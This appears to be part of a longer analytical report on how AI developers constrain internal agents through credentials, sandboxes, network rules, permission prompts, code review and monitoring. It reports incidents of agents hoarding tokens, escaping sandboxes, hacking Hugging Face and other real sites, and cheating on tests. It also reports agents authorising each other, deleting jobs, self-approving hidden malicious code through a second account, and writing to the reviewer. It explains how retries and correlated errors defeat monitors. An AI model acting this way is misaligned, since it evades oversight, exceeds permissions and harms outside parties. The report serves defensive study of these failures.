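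Lena's crash-checking agent has the same problem on a smaller scale. If she asks it to summarise the storage logs and it does, she has read them indirectly. An outsider can exploit the same weakness by planting instructions in a web page or email that an agent will read, an attack called prompt injection. In all these cases, somebody else misdirects a loyal deputy.

A misaligned agent reverses the roles, because the agent makes the request and a better-authorised program acts as the deputy. During the security work it began in April 2026, Anthropic started requiring internal services to verify each other's identity before communicating. These checks stop impostors and are necessary for any rule about who may request what. They would not have protected Hardy's billing file, because the operating system had correctly identified the compiler.

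### When an agent's reach exceeds its written permissions

One of the seven permissions the agent inherited from Lena lets it read the settings of shared services. An engineer may have once saved a password there for an account that can start large training jobs. If so, the agent can start those jobs too, even though that ability isn't on any list of Lena's permissions.

To find an agent's true reach, a security team would begin with the written permissions, add everything that any credential exposed by those permissions unlocks, and then repeat with the enlarged set:

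reach(0) = the written permissions

reach(n+1) = reach(n) ∪ the permissions of every credential that reach(n) exposes

The calculation ends when a round adds nothing new. In the example, the overlap arrangement avoids the problem because the agent never gets permission to read service settings. But if a careless script had printed the same password into an experiment log, the agent with three permissions would have had it too. Least privilege limits what an agent may open, but it does not guarantee that people have left no credentials in the places the agent can read.

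Anthropic's February 2026 report on the sabotage risk of Claude Opus 4.6, as NDTV quotes it, mentions "aggressive acquisition of authentication tokens in internal pilot usage". Anthropic listed this with other signs that the model was too eager to complete tasks, such as sending emails without authorisation. That reading is plausible, and collecting tokens is not evidence of a hidden plan. But it made a written list of permissions a poor guide to what the model could do during the pilot. It also makes scheming harder to detect, because a model that gathers tokens to finish a task would look much the same as one that gathers them for later use, until the tokens were used.

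An agent can also do more than its own permissions allow by asking another agent for help. Clinton describes an agent that Anthropic built to assist with production incidents. It could read production logs, use Slack, and draft a document afterwards. In November 2025, Anthropic replaced the agent's model, Claude Opus 4, with Claude Opus 4.5 and changed nothing else. During an incident, the agent noticed that it had found the cause before the human responder arrived, so it messaged a second agent that had permission to write code and asked for a fix. A person reviewed the fix before it went live.

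In Hardy's terms, the coding agent was the deputy. The incident agent's written permissions were the same as the day before, but it could now get production code changed, subject to that review. Clinton concludes that companies shouldn't set limits according to what today's model seems able to do, but also that the controls worked, since the exchange took place in a Slack channel where people could see it and the code still needed human approval. Both points seem right, but Anthropic learned how far the agent could reach by reading the logs afterwards. It has since made such exchanges a regular part of its incident response. The calculation above therefore has to include every agent that will act on another agent's request.

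The most direct remedy is to keep credentials out of the environment where the agent runs. Clinton says Anthropic consistently holds to the principle that this environment should never contain a credential worth stealing. In Claude Cowork's remote sessions, the agent sends its request to a separate server, which adds the real credential and passes the request on, so the agent can use the connection but has no key to copy. More than half of the code submitted for review at Anthropic by July 2026 came from an internal agent system that runs on temporary machines separated from the company's production keys.

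This protects the key, but the agent can still misuse the connection while it has access. The protection also applies only in environments a company has built this way. An agent running in an engineer's own terminal or browser may have all of the engineer's access, and Clinton warns that Claude Code and Claude for Chrome are riskier for that reason.

Outsiders have examined little of this so far. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends that independent evaluators working inside a company look at the restrictions on its internal agents and test whether the agents can bypass them. The first assessment of this kind, which METR carried out at Anthropic in March 2026, dealt with monitoring.

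### Standing access

Standing access is permission that is always active. The alternative is to grant access for one task and withdraw it afterwards. If an engineer with standing access needs a sensitive system for only two hours a week, anyone or anything that gets hold of the engineer's credentials can still use that access during the other 166 hours.

In early April 2026, Anthropic began a company-wide security effort, partly to cut standing access. It had concluded that its use of autonomous agents had outgrown traditional access controls. Fewer accounts, whether they belong to employees or to software, can now reach model weights or customer data at any time, and the company also retired some shared internal services. At one point, about 150 product engineers were working on security, reliability and privacy instead of their usual jobs. The post doesn't include figures for how many accounts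 lost or kept their access.

Anthropic also requires privileged cloud accounts to be reauthenticated every hour, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on the company document of the same name. A copied login therefore works for at most an hour, unless whoever has it can also reauthenticate.

Both measures work well against a thief who turns up at a random time, but less well against a misaligned agent that is doing the authorised work. A time limit doesn't constrain the engineer's agent during the two hours when it has access, and a misaligned model could wait for its next assignment. As companies give agents more of the work on sensitive systems, those periods of access will also grow to cover most of the week. Temporary access remains fully useful for the many agents that have no work to do on such systems.

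### Unrestricted agents on a sensitive cluster

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes a case in which these arrangements failed together. An employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Anthropic's logging and automated monitoring didn't cover this employee's AI use. Outdated instructions led the agent to start other agents without the usual permission checks, and the monitoring didn't cover those either. One of them deleted a large number of jobs, and Anthropic found out because the jobs were missing.

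The company believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs and made a mistake, but it can't confirm this because there is no monitoring record. If it is right, a permission to delete only jobs the agent had started would have been enough to prevent the accident.

Under least privilege, a helper agent should have no more authority than the agent that started it, and that agent should have no more than the person who started it. In this case, authority increased down the chain, though nobody seems to have decided that it should. The instructions were old, and no one had revisited them.

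Anthropic has since added controls that block actions rather than record them, and these would very likely have prevented the agents from skipping the checks. It said in its August 31 post that it was also building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards. Monitoring still doesn't cover every employee or all use of sensitive clusters. That gap is probably more serious for scheming than the deletion was, because vanished jobs are easy to notice, whereas an agent that had only read something it shouldn't have would have left no missing work to alert anyone.

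### How far the comparison with a human insider holds

This resembles a problem familiar to security departments, in which an employee misuses legitimate access. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026), a memo from Apollo Research and the AI Policy Network, makes the comparison explicit. The memo concerns US government agencies, but its definition of an insider also applies to an AI company. Under that definition, an insider has authorised access and takes actions that do damage, whether intentionally or not. One of the memo's human examples is Terry Childs, a network engineer for the city of San Francisco, who used his legitimate administrative access to the city's fibre-optic network to deny the city control over parts of it.

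An AI agent can meet both parts of that definition, and Pistillo and colleagues call the resulting risk "functionally indistinguishable" from that posed by human insiders. Yet most official insider programmes define an insider as a person, so they don't cover models. The memo calls for equivalents of the measures agencies use with staff: adversarial tests in the setting where the model will work, continuous monitoring, and agreed grounds for revoking its access. A year earlier, Martin and Mercer (2025) had complained in *I'm Sorry Dave* that AI and traditional personnel security were not meaningfully connected.

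The evidence that models would behave like bad insiders comes mostly from tests designed to provoke them, and according to the memo, such behaviour may not carry over to real use. Nadella (2026), Microsoft's chief executive, reaches a similar conclusion without that evidence in *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era*. He would treat models as insider risks because any capable actor with access to important systems, malicious or not, can make mistakes or be compromised.

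Nadella concludes that the controls on what a model can access and do must sit outside the model. This follows an old security principle that a program must not be able to bypass or tamper with whatever enforces its permissions. The agents on Anthropic's sensitive cluster didn't meet this standard, because whether the checks applied to a helper depended on how another agent had started it. Nadella also wants an authorised person to be able to stop a model mid-task, and no model to be the only check on its own work. His essay gives advice to organisations in general and doesn't describe how Microsoft sets up its own agents.

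As part of its safety case, Anthropic wrote in its February 2026 risk report that it expected Claude Opus 4.6 would not get higher security permissions than a single insider without further safeguards. The reasoning is that the company already protects its most sensitive resources, such as model weights, against some forms of insider risk. If a model has no more access than one employee, the protections that stop one bad employee should also obstruct the model.

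The wording is an expectation rather than a rule, and it sets a fairly high ceiling on access. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* says that Claude now routinely has enough access to take down an internal service, an idea the company would have dismissed a year earlier. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company does not claim that its security standard for model weights stops sophisticated insiders, and it says no frontier developer currently meets a standard that would. In February, Anthropic could still reply that Opus 4.6 was too unreliable to count as a sophisticated insider.

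The comparison is weakest on scale, because role-based access control defines authority for one session, while a model at a large developer runs in thousands at once. If 100 employees each have three sensitive permissions that nobody else has, and each runs one agent under inherited credentials, the model as a whole has 300 of these permissions. Each agent still passes the single-insider test because it has only three. Rules that separate two roles have the same weakness. Lena's company can forbid the researcher and evaluator roles in the same session, but the same model can still hold both in two sessions that each follow the rule. Requiring two people's approval is also a weaker safeguard if both rely on the same model's advice.

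The total matters only if the copies can act together. Anthropic argued in February that they mostly couldn't. A copy that developed a harmful plan would have to pass it to others through code, internal messages or similar channels, all in plain text and watched by software or employees. If a long and unusual message reached hundreds of copies over a few days, at least one person would probably see it. Anthropic also thought the first attempt to spread such a plan might fail, or produce erratic behaviour that people would notice. It acknowledged that its argument is weaker if someone has tampered with the training data, because they could have planted instructions for coordinating in advance, and the copies would then have less to tell each other.

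That argument was reasonable for Opus 4.6 in February, but it relied on messages between agents being conspicuous. By July, Clinton was describing agent-to-agent communication in chat channels as the norm at Anthropic, with people following along. People can still see the channels, but there are now many more routine messages in them, so an odd one stands out less. Some harms, such as uniformly weak safety research, can happen without any messages between agents.

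Agents also differ from employees in speed. Clinton cites a 2026 survey by the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, in which organisations took an average of 67 days to contain an insider incident. An agent running without a break would work about 1,600 hours in that time. On the other hand, a company can cut off every copy of a model at once, which it could never do with its staff. Claude Cowork has a single switch that disconnects all users' agents from outside systems, including agents in the middle of a task. Somebody still has to notice a reason to use it, and a wrong decision does more damage when agents do more of the company's work.

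## Tool limits, sandboxes and network access

Credentials determine which systems will accept an agent's requests, but other limits restrict which requests it can make. Most of these limits apply on the machine where the agent runs. Suppose Lena's agent, still trying to find out why her experiment crashed, decides it needs a newer version of a software library. Its tools must be able to download the library, and the download must comply with rules about commands, files and network traffic. If those rules don't settle whether to allow the download, a person or another model decides.

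| Limit | Who or what decides | Cost in speed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool list | A fixed rule, set before the task | None during the task, but the agent can't do jobs that need a missing tool | One general tool can replace many missing ones |
| Command rule | A fixed rule for approved commands, usually a person for the rest | A wait for each unlisted command | The same command can have very different effects |
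| File limits | A fixed rule | Very little | Old permissions stay in force |
| Sandbox | A fixed boundary | Set-up time, and missing data or software | Flaws in the sandbox or in services it can reach |
| Network rule | A fixed rule, with exceptions that people add | A wait for each new exception | A permitted service may have wider access than the agent |
| Approval by a person | The user or an administrator | However long the person takes to answer | Tired people approve too much |
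| Automatic approval | Another model | A short delay | The reviewer can misjudge an action |

### From the tool list to the network rule

An agent can act only through the tools that its software provides. Without a browser tool, for example, Lena's agent can't open a web browser. But a short tool list may be less strict than it looks, because a coding agent is of little use without the command line, which can do the work of many other tools.

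This is why companies also have rules about commands. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) reconstructed the controls at a generic AI company from public documents. They assume that an agent can run commands that begin in an approved way but usually needs a person's approval for any others. The beginning of a command is only a rough guide to its effect. For example, Lena's agent is allowed to start experiments, but what an experiment does depends on a script the agent has just edited.

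File limits specify which folders an agent may read or change. They are quick and predictable, but people forget to update them. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) found no way within the app to withdraw Claude Cowork's access to a folder once they had granted it. New sessions started without the old permissions, but reopened sessions still had them.

A sandbox is an isolated computing environment meant to keep a program's actions from affecting anything outside it. Its limits apply whether or not an action is wise. If the agent deletes every file inside, staff can start again with a fresh copy. But the agent often needs something from outside, such as a dataset or a software library, and each connection people add to provide it leads to another system that also has to be secure.

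During the security effort it began in April, Anthropic set its computing clusters to block all outbound network traffic by default, unless someone has made an exception. The main benefit is that oversights are easier to notice. If an engineer forgets to add an exception, the agent gets stuck and someone complains. If traffic were allowed by default, a forgotten restriction would leave a connection open, and probably nobody would complain.

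### Allow, block or ask

Michael and Roesner's summer 2026 survey covers 21 proposed systems that let users set an agent's permissions. Michael and Roesner found that the designers had three main aims: to save users work, to state the rules precisely, and to enforce them without relying on an AI model's judgement. Each system addressed at least one of these aims, but none fully achieved all three.

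The aims conflict because someone has to write the precise rules. Lena can easily tell an agent not to touch other teams' jobs, but enforcing this requires a definition of which jobs belong to whom. Some systems have a model turn the user's sentence into a rule, which saves work but adds the risk that the model gets it wrong. Twelve of the 21 use ordinary program code or ask the user, rather than relying on a model for enforcement.

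Michael and Roesner also tested five commercial agents in May and June: Claude, Claude Cowork, ChatGPT in its chat and agent modes, and OpenAI's coding agent Codex. Most either prompted the user for approval constantly or gave the user little control. ChatGPT's chat mode required approval for every action that a permission covered, and users couldn't give it in advance. Its agent mode, which operates a browser on a remote computer, had no permission settings for that browser.

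Claude was harder to predict because, with a tool set to "Needs approval", it sometimes approved an action itself without telling the user, as when it created an email draft. Codex was more open about automatic review. Users had to switch it on, but it then applied to every tool in the session. These were public products. The versions that employees use may have different settings, but their designers still have to choose whether to interrupt a person for approval or rely on a model's judgment.

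All but one of the 21 proposals assume that the agent means well but may make mistakes or follow instructions planted by an outsider. The exception concerns the company that provides the agent. The assumption matters less for a fixed rule, which blocks the same traffic whatever the agent intends, than for a reviewing model, which may have to judge an action partly by the agent's own account of it. Pistillo and colleagues quote OpenAI's warning that its automatic reviewer "should not be treated as a guarantee of security". Users can also change which kinds of action such a reviewer blocks.

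The response to a block can matter as much as the reviewer's accuracy. Suppose a reviewer catches 95% of forbidden actions, and attempts are independent. An agent that tries once has a 5% chance of success. If the reviewer only blocks the action and the agent keeps trying, the chance that at least one of 20 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If the first block ends the task, the chance stays at 5%, because a blocked agent can't try again.

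But ending the task wastes work when the reviewer is wrong. With one false alarm per 1,000 harmless actions, a task of 500 harmless actions would end early about 39% of the time, and Lena would soon switch the reviewer off. Anthropic has chosen to end the task in safety tests, which are easier to repeat. Since August, a classifier (a model that sorts actions into acceptable and unacceptable) has monitored the company's internal cybersecurity tests for attempts to escape and for unexpected internet access. When it flags an attempt, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

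### Why people grant broad permissions

Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input, according to a figure that Pistillo and colleagues take from Anthropic's October 2026 report on employment at the company. At that rate, a ten-hour session includes eight hours of waiting. If approvals caused half of the waiting, removing them would cut the session to six hours. Removing all the waiting would cut it to two hours, a fivefold speedup.

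Permission prompts probably account for only part of the 80%, since an agent also waits when it has finished and its user is away. But a user can remove the prompts' share of that waiting with one setting. A researcher running four agents that each ask a question every ten minutes is interrupted 24 times an hour. Research that Michael and Roesner cite found that people who face too many prompts tend to grant more than they should, so beyond some point, asking more often may make an agent less safe.

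Claude Code users can avoid permission prompts in two ways. In auto mode, a model approves or rejects actions. Another mode skips the permission checks and has no reviewer to replace them. Skipping them may be reasonable in a sealed sandbox with nothing valuable inside, but it is dangerous on a shared cluster, as Anthropic found when agents running without the usual checks deleted a large number of jobs.

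Permissions also grow because nobody is clearly responsible for the total. Carlucci and colleagues found that public documents describe the systems that enforce access rules, command lists and sandboxes, but don't identify who writes the policy for each. Reviewers check changes one at a time, so 50 reasonable exceptions can add up to a policy that nobody would have approved as a whole. The documents also name someone who can expand a model's deployment but nobody with the matching power to reduce it. Carlucci and colleagues note that companies may have people in these roles without saying so publicly.

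### Limits on Anthropic's internal agents

According to Anthropic, the most autonomous forms of internal agent use have either sandboxing or auto-mode classifiers. A sandbox limits the damage an agent can do regardless of its intentions, whereas a classifier checks the actions of an agent working in the real environment. An agent that has to work on live systems can't do its job in a sealed sandbox, so the agents with the most useful access may depend most on classifiers.

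Anthropic's training and evaluation work typically runs in sandboxes separated from its production systems. Since developing Mythos Preview, the company has used its own models to look for weaknesses in these sandboxes. Capable models are probably good at this, but a scheming model could report some weaknesses and withhold others.

After the summer's incidents, Anthropic searched recent internal evaluations of unreleased models and found no case in which a model had broken out of its sandbox tooling to reach forbidden outside resources. Models had used several mistakes in how people had set up the sandboxes, but had not compromised anything outside.

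The company also built a similar classifier for reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. It had to modify this version so that training wouldn't encourage the model to evade the monitoring, because a model that loses reward whenever a monitor catches it may learn to avoid being caught rather than to behave well.

### OpenAI and Hugging Face

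In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could attack software, in sandboxes that were supposed to have no internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems. An internal research model that OpenAI had not intended to release carried out most of this activity.

The sandbox failed because agents could reach a shared internal service that supplied software packages and had its own internet access. They exploited previously unknown flaws in the service. They also used it to exchange messages, although OpenAI had meant them to work separately.

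The evaluation also ran without the automatic reviewer and safety classifiers that OpenAI uses in its products, and without the monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works.

The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, obtained a limited amount of private data, and gained credentials for the company's messaging platform. Some private evaluation data ended up in a public dataset. Inside OpenAI, agents gained administrator control of a research cluster. The incident did not affect OpenAI's customer data or products.

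The agents did all this mainly to pass a test. OpenAI's models had never correctly answered 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed came from that group. Most of the agents had already obtained the required answer by cheating, but they kept working because they wrongly believed they would also be scored on their method. The extra work did not raise their scores.

Requiring an agent to ask for approval offers little protection if the agent can decide whose approval counts. In one exchange, an agent recognised that running code on Hugging Face's systems was outside its task and paused. Another agent then told it to go ahead, with a six-minute deadline, and the first accepted this as authorisation. Some other agents refused to take part, and a few acted to stop the transfer of private data.

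The agents' behaviour looks more like reckless cheating than a hidden long-term plan. Their activity had already caused a conspicuous outage of the package service on July 4, which a scheming model with the same skills would have had good reason to avoid.

OpenAI has since begun building stronger sandboxes, and network controls meant to stop one compromised service from opening a route to the internet by itself. It now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the pause covered some aspects of training. In late August, the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

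In later tests, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than 100-fold when OpenAI gave them ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software. The measure is fairly easy to apply, but it mainly changes what a model chooses to do, so it would be less dependable against a model that was only pretending to cooperate.

A separate case at OpenAI shows why a company has to keep retesting a sandbox. The long-running model whose access OpenAI paused spent an hour looking for a flaw in its sandbox that would let it post its work publicly, and found one. According to OpenAI, earlier models had given up at that step. A sandbox that contained an earlier model may have done so partly because that model stopped looking for a way out.

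### Evaluations run by outside testers

In Anthropic's incidents, a misunderstanding with a testing partner left the test environment connected to the internet, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases, all in tests built by the same partner. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but there was no network limit for them to bypass.

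Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four runs, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. Open Magazine's *CLAUDE FOUND THE INTERNET* reported that fifteen systems downloaded malware a model had uploaded, and that another model stole credentials.

To test whether the false statement about the simulation was to blame, Anthropic edited a transcript to make it clearer that the systems were real. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 still took offensive actions, even though it acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm. More accurate instructions alone would probably not have prevented these actions. Anthropic also notes that the models stayed focused on the assigned exercise, sometimes tried to stop, and never tried to hide what they had done.

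Anthropic concluded that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It paused outside cyber tests of unreleased models, then resumed them under new rules. By default, a test environment may now connect only to the model, and testers must verify this before every evaluation. They should also write boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", because a statement that there is no internet may be false.

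Testers should also confirm that each task has a solution, since agents often look for other routes when a task is impossible. OpenAI's 198 unsolved tasks suggest this is good advice. If a model goes outside the scope of the exercise, a monitor should end the run and alert a person.

The UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access in its tests, as was its standard practice then. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the intended scope that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Internet access made the tests depend much more on the model following its instructions. The institute no longer enables it by default.

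Other developers have had similar incidents. The Next Web mentions a Meta model that hacked a real company during a safety test. Pistillo and colleagues cite a September news report that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies. Google DeepMind had published the first version of an AI control roadmap in June.

### Anthropic's October review

The October review, by contrast, covered ordinary internal use as well as evaluations. In two of the four kinds of unintended action Anthropic described, Claude worked around a restriction, either to reach data that required a token or a fee, or to avoid limits in its own web-fetching tool. Restricting one tool gives limited protection if the agent looks for another way to do the same thing. Requiring a person's approval might have prevented the mistake with the sensitive form.

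Anthropic judged the harm minimal, notified the government agencies whose websites were involved, and briefed the White House. Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that the company also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. Removing access is a much stronger limit than giving the model another instruction, and it is easier to check. But this change applies to evaluations, and employees' agents often need the web for their work.

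### How long it takes to stop an agent

Before anyone can stop an agent, someone has to notice the problem and decide to act, which can take weeks.

OpenAI's agents first gained unintended internet access on May 26, and the company began stopping the evaluations 54 days later, on July 19. OpenAI says an internal team saw signs of both the messages and the internet access in late May, but the leaders who responded to the July outage didn't know how significant this was. They removed exposed credentials and had the package service rebuilt. The evaluations then resumed, and agents were back on the internet by July 8.

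OpenAI believes that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI had improved the monitor using what it learned from the incident, so this estimate probably overstates how well the monitor would detect something new. It is also weak evidence of whether the monitor would catch a model that keeps its plans out of its written reasoning.

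For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The alert may also come late, since Carlucci and colleagues identify a 30-minute monitoring delay in the published record. If a company had both delays, an agent that acted every ten seconds could take 360 actions before anyone paused it. OpenAI eventually aims to make shutdown fully automatic for severe problems.

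Someone also needs clear authority to stop an agent. Carlucci and colleagues found no person or body named in the public documents as having the power to pause or restrict a model's use. OpenAI says it is setting clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. The rule on restarts might have mattered more in July, when the company restarted the evaluations before it understood what the agents had been doing.

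Anthropic took even longer, discovering its January incident in August, long after the run had ended. It then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access and passed 9.2 million transcripts to Claude for review. Anthropic reported that the search found no further cases of similar or greater severity. Such a search can find past incidents and help prevent new ones, but it comes too late to stop the agent that caused the harm.

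## Code review and human checks on agents' work

Sandboxes and network rules limit an agent while it works, but the code it writes can keep running long after the session ends. That code runs with the permissions of whatever system it becomes part of. If Lena's agent edits the library that every team uses to save training data, the new version will run inside training jobs that the agent had no permission to open. Companies therefore require code review, in which a person or an automated reviewer checks each change to important code before the company accepts it.

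### From draft to release

Suppose Lena's agent finds two causes for the crash. Her own script used an outdated setting, which the agent corrects immediately. The shared library also has a bug, which takes longer to fix because other teams depend on the library.

The agent first drafts the fix in a separate copy of the code. According to Clinton's *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*, Anthropic's security team tries to influence this stage by writing secure-coding guidelines into files that agents read. A plugin also suggests security improvements while the agent works. These measures probably prevent many accidental mistakes, but a misaligned agent could read the guidelines and ignore them.

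Next, the agent opens a pull request, which is a proposal to merge the change into the shared codebase, and describes what the change does. Some automated tests then check that the library still saves files correctly, and others check invariants, which are properties that must hold whatever else changes. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report gives the example of two machines that should not be able to send each other network traffic, and a test can check that they can't. This kind of test works regardless of what the author intended or how convincing the description is. However, someone has to think of the property first and state it precisely, and nobody can write an equivalent test for whether a safety experiment was worth running.

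In February, Anthropic also had a Claude model check proposed changes for common errors, obvious security vulnerabilities, and mismatches between a change's stated purpose and its actual effects. The mismatch check is probably the most useful against sabotage, because a saboteur has to describe the change as something harmless. By the time of Clinton's later account, several agents were reviewing every pull request, each with a narrow focus and access to information about past incidents.

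Human review changed the most during 2026. In February, Anthropic wrote that people reviewed code before it entered shared codebases. Clinton describes a system that reserves human review for "regulated or truly critical code". The company sorts its code by risk. Some entire codebases still require a person's approval, but elsewhere Claude can review and merge a change. Anthropic logs the reasons for each automated approval, and people check a sample that favours riskier changes. Clinton also writes that engineers own the final approval, though this does not necessarily mean they have read the code.

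Finally, the company releases the change, usually after testing it in a staging environment, a copy of the live system. If something goes wrong with a website, engineers can often restore the old version in minutes. Flaws in training code are harder to undo, because they may have already shaped a model by the time a sampled check finds them. In February, Anthropic discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview after noticing that the model had learned to exploit flaws in how its work was scored. The company could go back because it had saved an earlier copy and caught the problem within days.

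In one sign of trouble, the model had begun writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments, even on tasks where nobody had mentioned a reviewer. Anthropic thinks the model picked up the habit from training tasks that did mention one. This shows that training can teach a model to write for whoever checks its work as well as to do the work, though it doesn't suggest a hidden plan.

Code review also has to be compulsory. On very rare occasions, Claude Opus 4.6 tried to force changes onto the main branch of a repository, the version of the code that everyone shares. If the repository blocks such attempts, the agent's willingness to follow the review process matters less. Requiring two approvals also does little if the company can't tell that they came from two different people. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, an agent in the UK AI Security Institute's July tests hid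 malicious code inside a genuine bug fix that it proposed to a public software project, then used a second account under its control to make the change look approved.

### Code that never reaches the gate

The agent's correction to Lena's own script went through none of these steps. She ran the script again and it worked. Research organisations have a lot of code like this, and reviewing all of it would be slow and mostly pointless, since researchers throw much of it away within days.

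According to Anthropic's February report, human review covered the large majority of nontrivial code used directly in model development or infrastructure, but only some research code. The automated reviewer also mainly covered infrastructure, because researchers merge their code into the main codebase less consistently. The table shows which code is typically reviewed, though practice will vary between teams.

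| Work | Typical check before it takes effect | What a harmful change could affect |
|---|---|---|
| Production code and shared infrastructure | Tests, automated review and, for critical code, a person's approval | Customers, security and every team's jobs |
| Code used directly in training | Much the same | Future models |
| Personal experiments | The user's approval of the agent's edits, if the user hasn't switched it off | Results that guide later research |
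| One-off analyses | The reader's sense of whether the answer looks right | Conclusions about a model's safety |
| Cluster jobs | Permission to start the job | Shared computing time and other people's work |

At a company that uses a model as a researcher, the work that goes unreviewed includes much of the evidence on which the company bases decisions, whereas at an ordinary software company it is the unimportant work. Suppose a model fails 12 of 200 safety tests, or 6%. An analysis script wrongly treats eight of the failures as technical errors and drops them, leaving four failures in 192 tests, or about 2%. Nobody merges the script into a codebase, so it doesn't go through code review. The 2% figure appears in a chart in a report, and the people who read the report may never see the code. A tired researcher could make the same mistake, which is partly why it would be hard to recognise as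 sabotage.

Some experiments suggest that models are capable of this sort of interference. In simulations Anthropic published, AI agents mislabelled transcripts to influence what happened later. The researchers designed these scenarios to be high-stakes, so the results are weak evidence of how often models would do this in normal work. But companies do give models jobs like labelling transcripts, and they rarely check the work line by line.

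The remaining human check on such work is often the permission prompt. In February, Anthropic judged this check weak because almost everything people saw was harmless and they had stopped being careful. Most users also approved code changes and simple commands automatically. Employees still often skimmed or read what the agent wrote, but skimming is a poor way to find a deliberately hidden flaw.

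Training environments, which consist of the tasks a model practises on and the software that scores its attempts, lie somewhere between the two kinds of code. Anthropic had automated the review of all its environments, and people decided what to do about those that a monitor flagged. By spring 2026, teams were producing environments faster than the company could vet them. In April it froze changes for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the environments in its production mix, for problems ranging from broken tasks to scoring that a model could cheat.

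Human review sometimes made this process worse. Anthropic found that reviewers had dismissed some correct flags as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in training too long. The company is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag. It also found that misconfigurations had caused some runs to train on the model's chain of thought, which it tries hard to avoid because this could teach a model to hide its reasoning. Deliberate sabotage might also get into training unnoticed, since accidental errors this serious did.

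### How well people review AI-written code

Anthropic warned in the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which Pistillo and colleagues quote, that "teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand". In the same sentence, it mentioned teams relying on model assistance for tasks that affect the integrity of evaluations. OpenAI made a similar point about the future, writing that if companies are careless about AI systems that improve themselves, people could end up "unable to provide oversight on research processes they no longer understand". Anthropic's warning is more immediate because it concerns ordinary code changes and could come true without a large advance in AI capabilities.

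The volume of code is one limit on human review. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reported in the summer that human code review had become the constraint on Anthropic's engineering. According to Clinton, the company's engineers now ship on average eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025. If a reviewer used to spend half an hour on each change, eight times as many changes of the same size would leave less than four minutes for each, assuming the same working hours. The reviewer could skim, let a queue build up, or hand some of the changes to a model.

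Anthropic chose the third option, and Clinton makes a reasonable case for it. Software that people have reviewed regularly ships with security bugs. The present automated checks would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on Claude's website. The share of pull requests that receive substantive comments has also risen from 16% to 54%, as the company gained confidence in review agents that have to prove their findings. Clinton also cites the software company Intercom, which automatically approves 19% of its pull requests. Its downtime from faulty changes fell by 35% while its deployments doubled.

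These figures mostly concern accidents. The bugs behind past incidents had already got through the old process, so testing the new process on them shows which of those bugs it would catch, but not whether it would miss others that people used to catch. Comments show only that a reviewer had something to say. Downtime is a good measure of changes that break the software, but a saboteur would want it to keep working.

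Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that it is unclear how often errors introduced by AI escape human review. They suggest that companies record the proportion of AI-generated work found to have defects and compare it across levels of oversight. If code that a person read closely had half as many defects as skimmed code, a company would know how much the closer reading helped. The comparison would need care because people read the riskiest code most closely, and the company can count only the defects that someone eventually finds.

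People may also defer to the agent whose work they are judging. Pistillo and colleagues cite a recent trial by Anthropic researchers on research judgement calls. In 86% of cases, participants chose the option that their AI agent had secret instructions to favour. Some would presumably have chosen it anyway, so the figure overstates the agents' influence, but a reviewer who learns what a code change does from the agent's description is in a similar position.

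Chan and colleagues point out that AI systems leave logs and written reasoning that make their work easier to audit than a person's. A company can often read what an agent wrote before it changed a file, but it has no such record of what an engineer was thinking.

### What a second reviewer adds

Suppose a code reviewer misses 5% of harmful changes, the same miss rate as the command reviewer in the earlier example. Stopping the agent at its first detected attempt is just as important here, but a company can also try to lower the miss rate.

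Adding a second reviewer with the same 5% miss rate would reduce the combined rate to 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%, if the two reviewers' mistakes were independent. But if both miss the same things, the second catches nothing new and the rate stays at 5%.

Real reviewers probably fall somewhere in between. Suppose both always miss the same 2% of harmful changes, perhaps because those changes involve a technique neither has learned to recognise, and otherwise make independent mistakes. To miss 5% overall, each must miss a proportion *q* of the other 98%:

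0.02 + 0.98*q* = 0.05, so *q* ≈ 0.031

Together they then miss 0.02 + 0.98*q*², or about 2.1%. A third reviewer of the same kind would only lower this to 2.0%.

| Reviewers (invented figures) | Harmful changes missed | At least one success in 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| One | 5% | 64% |
| Two, with independent mistakes | 0.25% | 5% |
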